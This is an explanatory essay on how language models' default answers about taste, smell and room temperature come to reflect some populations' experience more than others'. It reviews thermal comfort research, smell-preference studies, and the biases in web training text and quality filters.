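# Whose experience AI systems describe: cultural bias in answers about taste, temperature and comfort

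## What does it mean to say that a model answers from someone's experience?

A large language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them what to cook and where to set the thermostat as well as about history and code. A model is culturally biased if its answers consistently fit the lives of some populations better than those of others. Researchers have mostly looked for this bias in answers about values, customs and facts, but it can also affect answers about bodily sensation, such as how a dish tastes or whether a room is warm. A model can't taste food or feel temperature, so its answers on these subjects come from what people have written about them, and some populations have written far more than others.

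Until recently, a British designer of new homes had a formal reason to call 26 °C warm for a bedroom. Under the 2017 edition of TM59, a method for checking building designs for overheating, a bedroom failed if it was above 26 °C for more than 1% of the year's hours between 10 pm and 7 am, according to the government report *Research into overheating in new homes phase 1*. That allowed about 33 hours a year. CIBSE (2026), the engineers' body behind the method, has since introduced a new bedroom test, which counts overheated nights by their mean temperature, according to HBD Online's *TM59*. In Singapore, 26 °C is within the recommended range for air-conditioning. Officials there encourage residents to set the temperature at home and at work to 25 °C or higher, according to the Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment's *Launch of Go25 National Movement* (2025).

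The British limit was a design rule and the Singaporean one is an energy-saving target, so neither measures how people feel. In both countries, people will disagree with their neighbours about the same room. Still, "yes, that is too warm" is a reasonable answer in Leeds and an odd one in Singapore.

A question like this is underspecified, meaning that its right answer depends on a place or person it does not name. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any query that leaves out context a good answer needs. One of its examples is "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer depends heavily on the asker's blood pressure. Such queries are common. Of 3,580 queries drawn from five standard test sets for models, 1,881 were labeled as needing more context by all three judge models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). A default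 answer is what a model gives to an underspecified question when it has no information about who is asking.

### How writing becomes a default answer

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict words from web pages, books and other writing, known as the training text. Lin (2024) explains in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that the program splits text into tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word, and learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which has learned only from the training text. It can continue a passage but is not yet much of an assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on human or automatic ratings of the answers it produces, which turns it into the kind of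 model that people chat with.

A model's answers depend on whose writing it learned from. Lin illustrates this with the opening "Mao Zedong was", for which a model computes a likely continuation. Lin expects that, without training on human ratings, a model trained only on English or traditional Chinese text would continue more negatively than one trained only on simplified Chinese text, though neither model holds an opinion of Mao. By the same reasoning, the likely ending of "A bedroom at 26 °C is" depends on where the people who wrote about bedrooms lived.

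The phrase "answers from someone's experience" is shorthand for a default answer that matches what members of one population would report about their own sensations, but not what members of another would report. The match may be poor even for the favoured population, because much of what people sense is never written down. Lin compares models to people blind from birth, who can infer much about how animals look from other things they know, but whose inferences differ from sighted people's knowledge, especially about colour. Post-training also pushes answers towards what developers and raters prefer, so the experience a model reproduces need not be that of the people who contributed the most training text.

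### Three failures

People often run together three different things that can go wrong in such an answer.

One possibility is that the model does not know how people elsewhere live, where knowing means giving the right answer when the question names the place or the people. For example, a user might ask how green mango with salt and chilli tastes to people who grew up snacking on it, and the model might wrongly answer that they put up with an unpleasantly sour, unripe fruit. Something similar happens with moral values. The cultural psychologist Mohammad Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that models mostly get the moral values of the United States, Belgium or Germany right, and get those of Egypt and Turkey wrong in systematic ways. Language does not seem to explain this. In a study by Atari's group that PsyPost describes, the researchers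 surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the same local languages, but the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

A model can also have the knowledge and not use it, which is silent assumption. For example, a user might ask whether 26 °C is warm for a bedroom, and the model might answer that it is far too warm and recommend 18 °C, then call 26 °C an ordinary setting once she adds that she lives in Singapore. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report a real case in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. They call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. They measure it by taking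 a model's performance on English questions that include a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracting its performance on the same questions in the local language without that sentence. A large gap suggests that the model has knowledge it does not apply. A small gap can still mean that the model lacks the knowledge, if it performs poorly in both conditions.

Assuming a setting can be reasonable. If nine in ten askers lived in cool climates, advice for a cool climate would serve more of them than a question back would. But the guess should fit most askers, who may not live where most writers of the training text do. A guess also does less harm when the reader can see it. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) put location-dependent questions to four models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. When the prompt stated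 the relevant fact about the user, at least 99% of answers fitted the user's country; when the models saw only the question, 8 to 11% did. A low figure is partly to be expected, since no single answer fits every country. The more important finding is that most answers given without the user's details assumed a Western setting without saying so.

The remaining failure is false generality, where the model states one population's experience as that of people in general. For example, a model asked what makes a bed comfortable might answer that the human body needs a thick mattress on a raised frame, and that people sleep badly on a mat on the floor. Millions of people prefer to sleep on floor mats. Unlike silent assumption, this failure can occur even when the model guesses correctly about the user. The asker in Leeds may own that kind of bed and find the advice useful, but she has still learned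 something untrue about other people. Knowing more about floor mats or where she lives would not necessarily fix the model's answer. The model has to name the population that its claim is about.

There is some evidence of this failure outside questions about sensation. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), researchers prompted language models to answer value surveys as a "typical person" and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which positions countries by their people's values. The answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe.

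Models also tend to write about American life as insiders and about much of the rest of the world as outsiders. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, had GPT-4o and four small open models write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in ten countries, and used another model to classify each reporter as a cultural insider or outsider. In scripts set in the United States, the reporter was classified as an insider over 88% of the time on average. In scripts set in Papua New Guinea, the reporter was classified as an outsider in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Any single script can reasonably have a foreign reporter, so the bias lies in how much the rate differs between countries.

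False generality is also the hardest of these failures to catch. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) point out that existing tests on cultural questions largely check whether the facts in an answer are right and ignore how the answer frames them. Their framework looks for generalizing language, defined as claims that attribute a trait to all members of a group. But one of its criteria is a group term, such as a nationality, so it would probably miss a sentence that begins "most people find". They also dropped cues of physical participation, such as touching or eating, because they can't be verified from text alone. These choices are sensible for their purpose, but they leave out the kind of sentence that matters most for taste and warmth.

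### WEIRD populations and "Which Humans?"

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan popularised the label in 2010 for the populations that psychologists study most. In counts from the late 2010s, over 90% of participants in psychological experiments were in the United States, Canada and a few countries of Western Europe. This skew matters more because these populations are not typical. They tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority than most of humanity.

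Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), with Henrich as senior author, extended this worry to language models in *Which Humans?* Other researchers had reported that models gave "human-like" answers, and the team asked which humans those answers resembled. They treated OpenAI's GPT as another country in the World Values Survey, for which interviewers had asked 94,278 people in 65 nations about trust, religion, politics and other topics. They put the survey's questions to GPT, sampled 1,000 responses to each, and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

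The study's best-known number is a correlation of −.70 between a nation's cultural distance from the United States and how closely GPT's answers resembled those of its people. The greater the distance, the weaker the resemblance. Atari and colleagues measured resemblance by correlating each nation's average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables. They then correlated these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance, available for 49 of the nations. Squaring −.70 gives .49, so cultural distance is associated with about half of the variation in resemblance between nations. In the abstract, the team attach the −.70 to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey answers. Resemblance also rose with income per head and the UN's Human Development Index, at .85 for each, and with the share of people online, at .69.

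Two smaller tests went beyond survey answers. In one, GPT had to pick the two most closely related items out of three, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies more often pair items by abstract category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair them by relationship (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were most like those of Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish participants. In the other test, the team asked GPT to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as WEIRD respondents do, whereas people in many other societies would name family ties and social roles. This second test comes closest to false generality, because the team asked about the average person and GPT described a minority of the world's people.

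The study's central pattern looks solid. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), another early study, likewise found default answers closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Atari told MacAndrew that repeating the analysis with newer models, and with the questions in Spanish, left the results largely unchanged. The correlation of −.70 adds less evidence than it may seem to, because it is based on each country's distance from the United States. GPT's answers were already close to the American ones, so a negative correlation was to be expected. GPT was also an outlier on some dimensions of the data, unlike any human population, so "closest to Americans" should not be read as "like Americans". Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, an idea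 they sum up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but they did not test it by varying the training text. The correlation with internet use fits their explanation, but it would also fit others, because countries with more internet use are mostly rich.

The larger gap is that *Which Humans?* tested a 2023 model on values, thinking style and self-description, but not on flavour or room temperature. Atari and colleagues do mention that even smell differs substantially between populations, so there is variation a model could miss. But a model that resembles Americans on trust and religion may not resemble them on sourness or on the comfort of a bedroom at 26 °C. Inferring that it does is plausible, because the same training text supplies both kinds of answer, but the study didn't test it.

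## How much do people differ in taste and in thermal comfort?

We can tell whether a model's answer is biased only by comparing it with what people in different places would report. We can do this for temperature because researchers have collected more than 100,000 records from people in real buildings. The evidence on taste and smell is more limited, but it suggests that culture matters less than the idea of a national palate implies, at least for simple smells.

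### Predicting how warm a room feels

Researchers usually ask people for a thermal sensation vote, which is a point on a seven-point scale: cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) or hot (+3). The most widely used formula for predicting these votes is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger developed in 1970. It estimates the average vote of a group, not the vote of any one person.

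*Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (Das, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists the six inputs to a model of thermal comfort. Four describe the room: air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed and humidity. Radiant temperature is the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces. Someone beside a cold window loses heat to the glass even when the air is warm. The other two, clothing and activity, describe the people.

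The two personal inputs are clothing insulation, measured in clo, and activity, measured in met. One met is 58.2 watts of body heat per square metre of skin. Proaño's *Analysis of Thermal Sensation* gives typical values for both. A suit is 0.96 clo, trousers with a short-sleeved shirt are 0.57, and walking shorts with the same shirt are 0.36. Sitting quietly is 1 met, walking about is 1.7 and sleeping is 0.7.

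The formula starts from a heat balance. The body produces heat all the time and loses it by radiation to nearby surfaces, by convection to the air, by evaporation from the skin and through breathing. Fanger calculated how much heat a person would lose in a given room if their skin temperature and sweating were those of a comfortable person doing the same activity. The thermal load, L, is the heat produced minus this loss. If L is positive, the body has surplus heat to get rid of and the person tends to feel warm. The international standard ISO 7730 converts the load into a vote with this equation:

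PMV = (0.303 × e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

M is the heat the body produces, and both M and L are in watts per square metre. For someone sitting quietly, the part in brackets comes to about 0.065, so a surplus of 10 watts per square metre gives a PMV of +0.65, between neutral and slightly warm. For someone walking about, the same surplus gives about +0.37.

The heat balance is physics and holds for any human body, but the step from load to vote is empirical. Fanger fitted it to the votes of people in climate chambers, rooms where experimenters control the air, the surfaces and everyone's clothing. Most of those people were young Americans and Danes, a WEIRD sample (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Chamber studies still have a reputation for using such subjects. Földváry, Cheung and colleagues excluded them from the collection described in *Development of the ASHRAE Global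 Thermal Comfort Database II* because they wanted people doing their normal work in real buildings, not "paid college students".

PMV still strongly influences buildings. ASHRAE, the American engineers' society for heating and cooling, recommends a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5 in Standard 55, its standard for thermal comfort. Fanger also estimated the share of people who would be dissatisfied at each PMV, and his estimate never falls below 5%, even at a PMV of 0.

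PMV predicts individual votes poorly. *Revisiting individual and group differences in thermal comfort based on ASHRAE database* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a test in which PMV matched the sensation people reported only 34% of the time. That test is a little unfair, because PMV predicts a group's average vote, and even a correct average will miss most of the people who scatter around it. But PMV also has no input for the climate people are used to, so it gives the same prediction for someone who has always lived in Oslo and someone who has always lived in Jakarta if they wear the same clothes and do the same work in the same room.

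### Why comfort follows the weather

The main alternative is the adaptive comfort model, in which the comfortable indoor temperature rises with the recent outdoor temperature. Richard de Dear and Gail Brager developed the American version in the 1990s from a first ASHRAE database. According to Földváry and colleagues, it held about 22,000 questionnaire responses from 52 field studies in 160 buildings, mostly offices. In 2004 the model became the basis of ASHRAE's rules for naturally ventilated spaces where the occupants control the conditions, for example by opening windows. The formula is short:

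comfort temperature = 0.31 × mean outdoor temperature + 17.8 °C

With an outdoor mean of 10 °C, the formula gives a comfortable indoor temperature of 3.1 + 17.8, or 20.9 °C. With an outdoor mean of 30 °C, it gives 9.3 + 17.8, or 27.1 °C. So a 20 °C difference outdoors changes the comfortable indoor temperature by 6.2 °C.

Under Standard 55, about 80% of occupants are expected to accept temperatures within 3.5 °C of these values. The acceptable range is therefore 17.4 to 24.4 °C in the cool case and 23.6 to 30.6 °C in the hot one. The ranges overlap by less than one degree, so almost no single temperature would be a good answer for both places.

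By the same formula, a 26 °C bedroom is ideal when the outdoor mean is about 26.5 °C, slightly cooler than Singapore's average. In a British summer week with an outdoor mean of 16 °C, the ideal would be 22.8 °C and the upper limit 26.3 °C, so 26 °C would be warm but just acceptable. This is only a rough guide, because the model is based mostly on people awake in offices and doesn't cover air-conditioned rooms. Still, it shows that "far too warm" would be an overstatement even for many people in Leeds.

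The model uses recent weather, not nationality. A city with cold winters and hot summers can cover most of the range from 20.9 to 27.1 °C within a year, so the right answer may depend on the month as well as the country.

Pistore, Varin and Pasut (2023), in *Development of climate-based thermal comfort ranges from existing data*, describe three ways people adapt to temperature. Their bodies acclimatise, for example by changing how they sweat. They change what they do, by dressing differently or turning on a fan. Their expectations also shift, so that the same sensation bothers them less. Someone who moves to a new climate is likely to adapt over time, though it is easier to get used to rooms with closely controlled temperatures than to give them up.

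Some evidence suggests that people adapted to hot climates are less sensitive to warmth on their skin. *How humans adapt to hot climates learned from the recent research* (Tochihara, Wakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that compared ten Malaysian and ten Japanese men, matched for fitness and build, in a laboratory in Japan. When experimenters warmed their skin, the Malaysians tended to notice the warmth later and at a higher skin temperature. In a second study, 13 people who had grown up in the tropics but had lived in Japan for between five months and five years were still, on average, 3.3 °C less sensitive to warmth than people from temperate climates. These groups are small, but the results suggest that populations can differ in what feels warm to them, apart from any difference in how they describe it.

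### What the field records show

The second ASHRAE database is the largest collection of room measurements paired with the votes of people who were in the room at the time. Wang and colleagues combined it with the first database, for a total of 107,583 records from 28 countries, and estimated a neutral temperature, the temperature that corresponds to a vote of 0, for each of several groups.

| Group | Neutral temperature |
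|---|---|
| Continental climates | 22.9 °C |
| Temperate climates | 23.6 °C |
| Dry climates | 24.2 °C |
| Tropical climates | 26.3 °C |
| High-income countries | 23.6 °C |
| Other countries | 25.5 °C |
| Women | 24.7 °C |
| Men | 24.9 °C |

Climate makes the largest difference to thermal comfort, about 3.5 °C between tropical and continental climates. Sex makes almost no difference, although researchers have studied it most. Women's ratings did change more with each degree, which may be why they complain more often about rooms that are too hot or too cold.

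The table probably makes the differences between climates look more clear-cut than they are. Wang and colleagues looked at one factor at a time, and countries with tropical climates also tend to have lower incomes and different cooling systems. The study also predicted temperature from votes, rather than votes from temperature, so a group's neutral temperature depends partly on how warm its buildings were. Suppose everyone felt neutral anywhere between 22 and 27 °C. If Swedish offices ran at 22 to 24 °C and Thai offices at 25 to 27 °C, this method would give neutral temperatures of about 23 and 26 °C for people who were exactly alike. The gap of 3.5 °C may therefore overstate how much people differ.

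Proaño avoided this problem by predicting votes from room conditions. The calculation used 15,872 votes from offices and accounted for temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. Adding the person's country clearly improved the predictions in summer, even after allowing for differences between the original studies. It did not improve them in winter. So people in different countries seem to vote differently under the same measured conditions, at least in warm weather. But Proaño had few separate studies, which makes it hard to tell a country's effect from that of the researchers who worked there.

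Thermal comfort also differs within Europe. Pistore and colleagues analysed surveys from 1998 and 1999 in offices in France, Greece, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. People in these countries rated similar indoor conditions differently, so evidently no single temperature is comfortable for Europeans in general. Only 58 of the responses were Greek, which makes the results for Greece especially uncertain.

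The database covers the world very unevenly. Földváry and colleagues count 81,846 records in the second database, including 31,392 from Europe and 29,064 from Asia. Africa has 2,163, or under 3%, all from Tunisia and Nigeria. A single British study of offices supplied 20,997 records, about a quarter of the total and nearly ten times as many as all of Africa.

Homes are scarce too, with about two-thirds of the records coming from offices. For the question about the bedroom, the second database has 509 records from British homes but none from homes in Singapore. All 217 of its Singapore records come from air-conditioned offices. Anyone who uses these data to judge a language model is therefore comparing it with a sample that is itself geographically biased.

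### When "cool" means comfortable

In a thermal sensation vote, people choose a word from a scale, and those words do not mean the same thing in every language. *Differences in reported linguistic thermal sensation between Bangla and Japanese speakers* reports that *ISO 10551*, a standard for such scales, warned in 1995 that the choice of vocabulary in each language would bias the results.

Tochihara and colleagues report that in a survey of 601 Indonesians, 75% chose "cool" as the word closest to feeling thermally comfortable, while in a survey of 988 Koreans, about 80% associated the Korean word for "warm" with comfort. The Japanese word for "warm" is similarly positive. On the English scale, "cool" and "warm" both describe a departure from neutral.

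A much larger survey, part of the project described in *The Scales Project, a cross-national dataset* (Schweiker, Abdul-Zahra and colleagues, 2019), found a similar pattern. It collected 8,225 questionnaires in 21 languages from 26 countries. According to Tochihara and colleagues, people in hot climates tended to place comfort on the cold side of the scale, while those in temperate and colder climates tended to place it between neutral and slightly warm.

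In ordinary writing too, an Indonesian who calls a room cool may be recommending it, while an English writer may be complaining that it is cold, so an accurate word-for-word translation can turn praise into a complaint. Some of the difference between countries in the ASHRAE records could also come from vocabulary. Tochihara and colleagues treat the body's thermal sense as universal and its expression in words as variable, but their own findings on Malaysian skin suggest that the sense also varies somewhat.

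Words for flavour differ in similar ways. English uses "hot" for both heated soup and chilli, while Spanish has *caliente* for the first and *picante* for the second. Mandarin separates *là*, the burn of chilli, from *má*, the tingling numbness of Sichuan pepper, but many English menus call both spicy. English speakers can feel the difference but often leave it out when they write. A model whose training text about Sichuan food was mostly English would have fewer descriptions of the numbness to learn from.

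### Inherited taste and learned liking

Some differences in taste are inherited. The best-known example is the ability to taste phenylthiocarbamide (PTC), a synthetic compound that is very bitter to most people and almost tasteless to others. Most of this difference comes from variants of one gene, TAS2R38, which carries the instructions for one of the tongue's bitter receptors. The same receptor responds to some natural compounds in cabbage, broccoli and Brussels sprouts.

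The variants occur all over the world, though in different proportions. They also differ within families, so sprouts can taste more bitter to one sister than to another, even if they grew up eating the same meals. There are similar cases with smell. Some people who like coriander have a particular genetic signature, according to Advanced Science News' *Does smell preference depend on culture?* Knowing someone's country would help only a little in predicting these reactions.

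Chilli is different because much of people's liking for it is learned. Its active compound, capsaicin, triggers the nerve endings that respond to painful heat, and young children usually dislike chilli. Where it is part of ordinary meals, many children come to enjoy it after eating small amounts over the years. Regular eaters tend to find a given dish less hot than newcomers do, but they still feel the burn, and many say it is part of the pleasure.

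The answer to "Is this curry very hot?" depends on how strongly the person eating it feels the burn and whether they want it, and habit changes both. Since whole communities share eating habits, a default answer could consistently fit one population and not another. Still, plenty of people in chilli-eating countries avoid chilli, and plenty of people elsewhere love it.

### Which smells people like

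Much of what people call taste is smell, because aromas travel from the mouth to the nose during eating. Researchers have compared the effects of culture and individual preference most directly in studies of smell. Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, tested 225 people from nine non-Western cultures, including hunter-gatherers in the rainforest of South-East Asia, farmers in the highlands of Ecuador and city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand.

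Each person smelled ten pen-like devices, each with a single kind of molecule inside, and put them in order from most to least pleasant. The researchers used rankings because some of the groups do not normally use numbers or rating scales. They then divided the variation in the rankings into three parts:

- The molecule accounted for 41%. Some smells ranked high, and others low, almost everywhere.
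- Individual differences accounted for 54%. This part includes random error as well as personal taste, since a person who ranked the pens twice would probably not give exactly the same order.
- Culture accounted for 6%. (The three figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The 6% overstates the effect of culture. When the researchers shuffled people randomly between cultures, "culture" still accounted for 2%. To check that their method could detect a strong cultural effect, they also gave each culture its own artificial ranking of smells, and culture then accounted for 41%.

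Two people from the same culture had an average agreement score of 0.32 when their rankings of smells were compared, and two people from different cultures had 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Knowing that someone shares your culture therefore barely helps you predict whether they will like the smells you like.

Data from WEIRD people can sometimes give answers that fit other people too. Arshamian and colleagues trained a computer model on how residents of New York rated 466 other molecules, then used it to predict how people would rank the ten in the experiment. In each of the nine cultures, the model predicted people's rankings at least as well as the ranking of another member of the same culture did.

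The task was narrow, though. The researchers chose the ten molecules to range from unpleasant to pleasant according to New Yorkers, and people are more likely to agree on a set with such clear extremes than on ten middling smells. Rankings also hide overall differences, since a culture that disliked all ten smells and one that loved them all could rank them identically. Most importantly, participants smelled single molecules in pens rather than food. Arshamian and colleagues mention Swedish fermented herring, a delicacy to many Swedes with a smell that has been called the "most repulsive in the world". People who love it have learned what the smell goes with, and that knowledge plays little part in a test with unlabelled pens.

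Other studies suggest that culture may matter more. Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals*, asked people in 16 countries to rate smells on 12 qualities, including how pleasant, intense, bitter and edible they were. Country accounted for about 10% of the variation in people's overall rating patterns, age for about 1% and gender for 0.3%, leaving almost 90% unexplained.

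Surprisingly, country accounted for more of the variation in how intense people found the smells (17%) than in ratings of pleasantness (8%) or bitterness (3%). So people from different countries may disagree more about how strong a smell is than about whether it is nice. Some of this could come from how people use a rating scale, because someone who marks everything near the top will seem to find every smell intense. The participants were also mostly young, and most countries were represented by a single city.

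*Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* reports a larger role for culture. Participants from Africa, Asia, Europe and Oceania agreed to some extent about familiar, pleasant food smells, but their preferences also varied with culture and surroundings, and they tended to like smells they found familiar. This fits the example of chilli. Culture probably matters most when it determines which foods people have eaten many times, and least when they smell an unnamed pure chemical.

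### When a national average is also a poor answer

These results complicate the complaint that a model answers from the wrong population's experience. If people within a culture differ more than cultures differ from each other, replacing an American average with a Singaporean one will help less than expected.

Knowing a person's culture would hardly help predict how they ranked the smells in Arshamian and colleagues' experiment. The molecule alone accounts for 41% of the variation in rankings, and adding the person's culture raises that to about 47%. The rest depends on the individual or on chance. A model that gave everyone the same answer would make many mistakes about these smells, but few would be due to cultural differences.

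For temperature, climate could matter about as much as the differences between people in one room. In most of 25 field studies that Wang and colleagues examined, people's votes at the same indoor temperature spread over roughly 0.5 to 2 points of the seven-point scale, depending on the study and the measure of spread. If one point corresponds to a change of 2 to 3 °C, a common rule of thumb, the 3.5 °C gap between tropical and continental climates would be about 1.2 to 1.8 points, though this gap may be overstated for the reasons above.

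Researchers have not settled how large the group differences are. *Individual difference in thermal comfort* (Wang, de Dear and colleagues, 2018) reviewed earlier experiments and field studies and found no consistent conclusion. *Are we adequately accounting for human factors in analyses of thermal comfort* (2025) argues that the field should spend less effort on "one size fits all" answers and more on showing how much individuals vary.

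For the bedroom at 26 °C, knowing the user's location helps but is not enough. An answer that fits the local climate would be better than one that assumes Britain. But if a model told a user in Singapore that people there find 26 °C comfortable, it would still be overgeneralising, though about a smaller group, because some of her neighbours would be too warm and others would want a blanket. A language model that accounts for the climate and gets the average right may still not reproduce that spread.

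## Whose writing is in the training text?

A resident of Singapore who sleeps well at 26 °C can influence a model's default answer only if she writes about it in public, a web crawler collects the page and the developer's filters keep it. Most people do not meet all three conditions, and the share who don't is far higher in some populations than in others.

### From people to web pages

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a news report on the same figures, gives the share as 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. The share is 82% in towns and cities and 63% in rural areas. Most low-income countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, so the people offline probably include many of those who sleep in hot rooms without air-conditioning.

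Being online is also not the same as writing in public. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, point out that people outside WEIRD countries are less likely to be able to read and write, and less likely to publish where AI companies can easily collect the text. Even on sites that anyone can edit, few people do most of the writing. A relatively small group produces most of Wikipedia, and its editors are less likely to come from rural areas, as Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*

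The best-known collection of web text is the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that uses a program called a crawler to visit and save web pages. The crawler gathered 2.2 billion pages for November 2026 alone. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. It also lacks a family's messages about dinner, or a complaint about a stuffy bedroom in a private group.

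Publishers can also block crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced the effect on state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. Among state media pages in English, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 93% a year later, mainly because independent broadcasters had opted out. The effect on English as a whole is small because state media make up only about 0.2% of English pages, but they make up 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Singapore has 4.6 million English pages in the collection, the sixth-highest count, and all of them come from outlets that Li and colleagues class as state-controlled. Such pages may well report the official advice to set the air-conditioning to 25 °C, but they are unlikely to describe how a resident slept.

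Some of the newest writing comes from AI models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a higher share in English than in other languages. The figure was 11.6% for the most widely linked sites and 27.5% for the least linked, a group that includes small businesses and personal sites. One would hope to find people's own accounts of their kitchens and bedrooms on such sites. A new model trained on these pages learns partly from older models' default answers.

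### Languages and their speakers

In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) compared Common Crawl's page counts with numbers of speakers. The last column here divides the first share by the second, so 1 would mean that a language's share of pages equals its share of speakers.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of world speakers | Ratio |
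|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Relative to its number of speakers, English has about 13 times as many pages as Arabic. The imbalance had barely changed by July 2026, when 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages were in English, 1.3% in Turkish and 0.65% in Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Turkish thus had twice as many pages as Arabic, despite having far fewer speakers.

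These are counts of pages, not words, and *M-GATE* (2026) cautions that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts. But script can't explain every gap. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model, lists Italian at 4.8% of the documents in FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection of non-English web text, and Indonesian at 2.0%. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, and far more people speak Indonesian. This gap matters for a question about warm bedrooms because nearly everyone who grew up speaking Indonesian did so in the tropics.

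Several well-known models were trained on text that was much more heavily English than the web. According to Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, English made up about 93% of the training text for GPT-3, about 90% for Llama 2 and close to 90% for Claude 2. That is roughly twice its share of Common Crawl. The web's imbalance explains only part of the dominance of English in those models, and the developers' choices explain much of the rest.

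### What the filters remove

Raw web text is full of duplicates, spam and fragments of code, so developers run it through automatic filters. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. It gave higher scores to pages whose wording was more like the first group's.

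The researchers ran this filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher. Each effect was modest. For example, newspapers in areas with twice the home values had average scores one percentage point higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation between newspapers.

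The students' topics made a bigger difference. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points. In essays for an English-language exam, answers to a question that invited personal experience (is it best to travel in a group?) also scored much lower than answers to one about advertising. A sentence like "I found the soup too salty" combines a low-scoring subject with a low-scoring pronoun, although nobody designed the filter to remove descriptions of taste.

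In a later study, *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the United States. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to work out who had made each site and where, and tested ten filters on a sample page from each site. Filters meant to keep English text often gave low scores to English pages from Asia. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of these low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names. A food blog from Penang that uses Malay and Hokkien names for its dishes could easily have both features.

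Quality filters also removed some groups' pages more often than others'. When Lucy and colleagues removed the tenth of pages that looked least like Wikipedia, they lost about a fifth of the pages by people who described themselves as "mama" or "momma". But nearly all the filters kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, and a country's filter scores had no significant relationship with its GDP. The filters therefore do not simply favour rich countries or official sources, and who gets left out depends on the filter.

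Newer methods of selecting text may favor particular regions less. *QuRating* (2024), which selects text by qualities such as writing style and educational value, reports weaker geographic effects, with a mild preference for European websites when selecting for style. Educational value has since become a common goal. Cohere, a Canadian developer, writes in *Command A* (2025) that it raised the proportion of educational text in its web data because such text is relatively sparse online. More educational text probably helps a model explain why humid air feels warmer, but it is less likely to help the model describe how a particular bedroom felt to the person in it.

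### Why language is a weak guide to place

It is fairly safe to assume that Indonesian text represents Indonesia, but not that English text represents Britain and America. An English sentence about a warm bedroom could come from Leeds or Chennai. In the *Corpus of Global Language Use*, a project to collect comparable text from every country, English is expected in every region of the world. In *AboutMe*, India was the third most common country of origin for English-language websites, after the United States and the United Kingdom.

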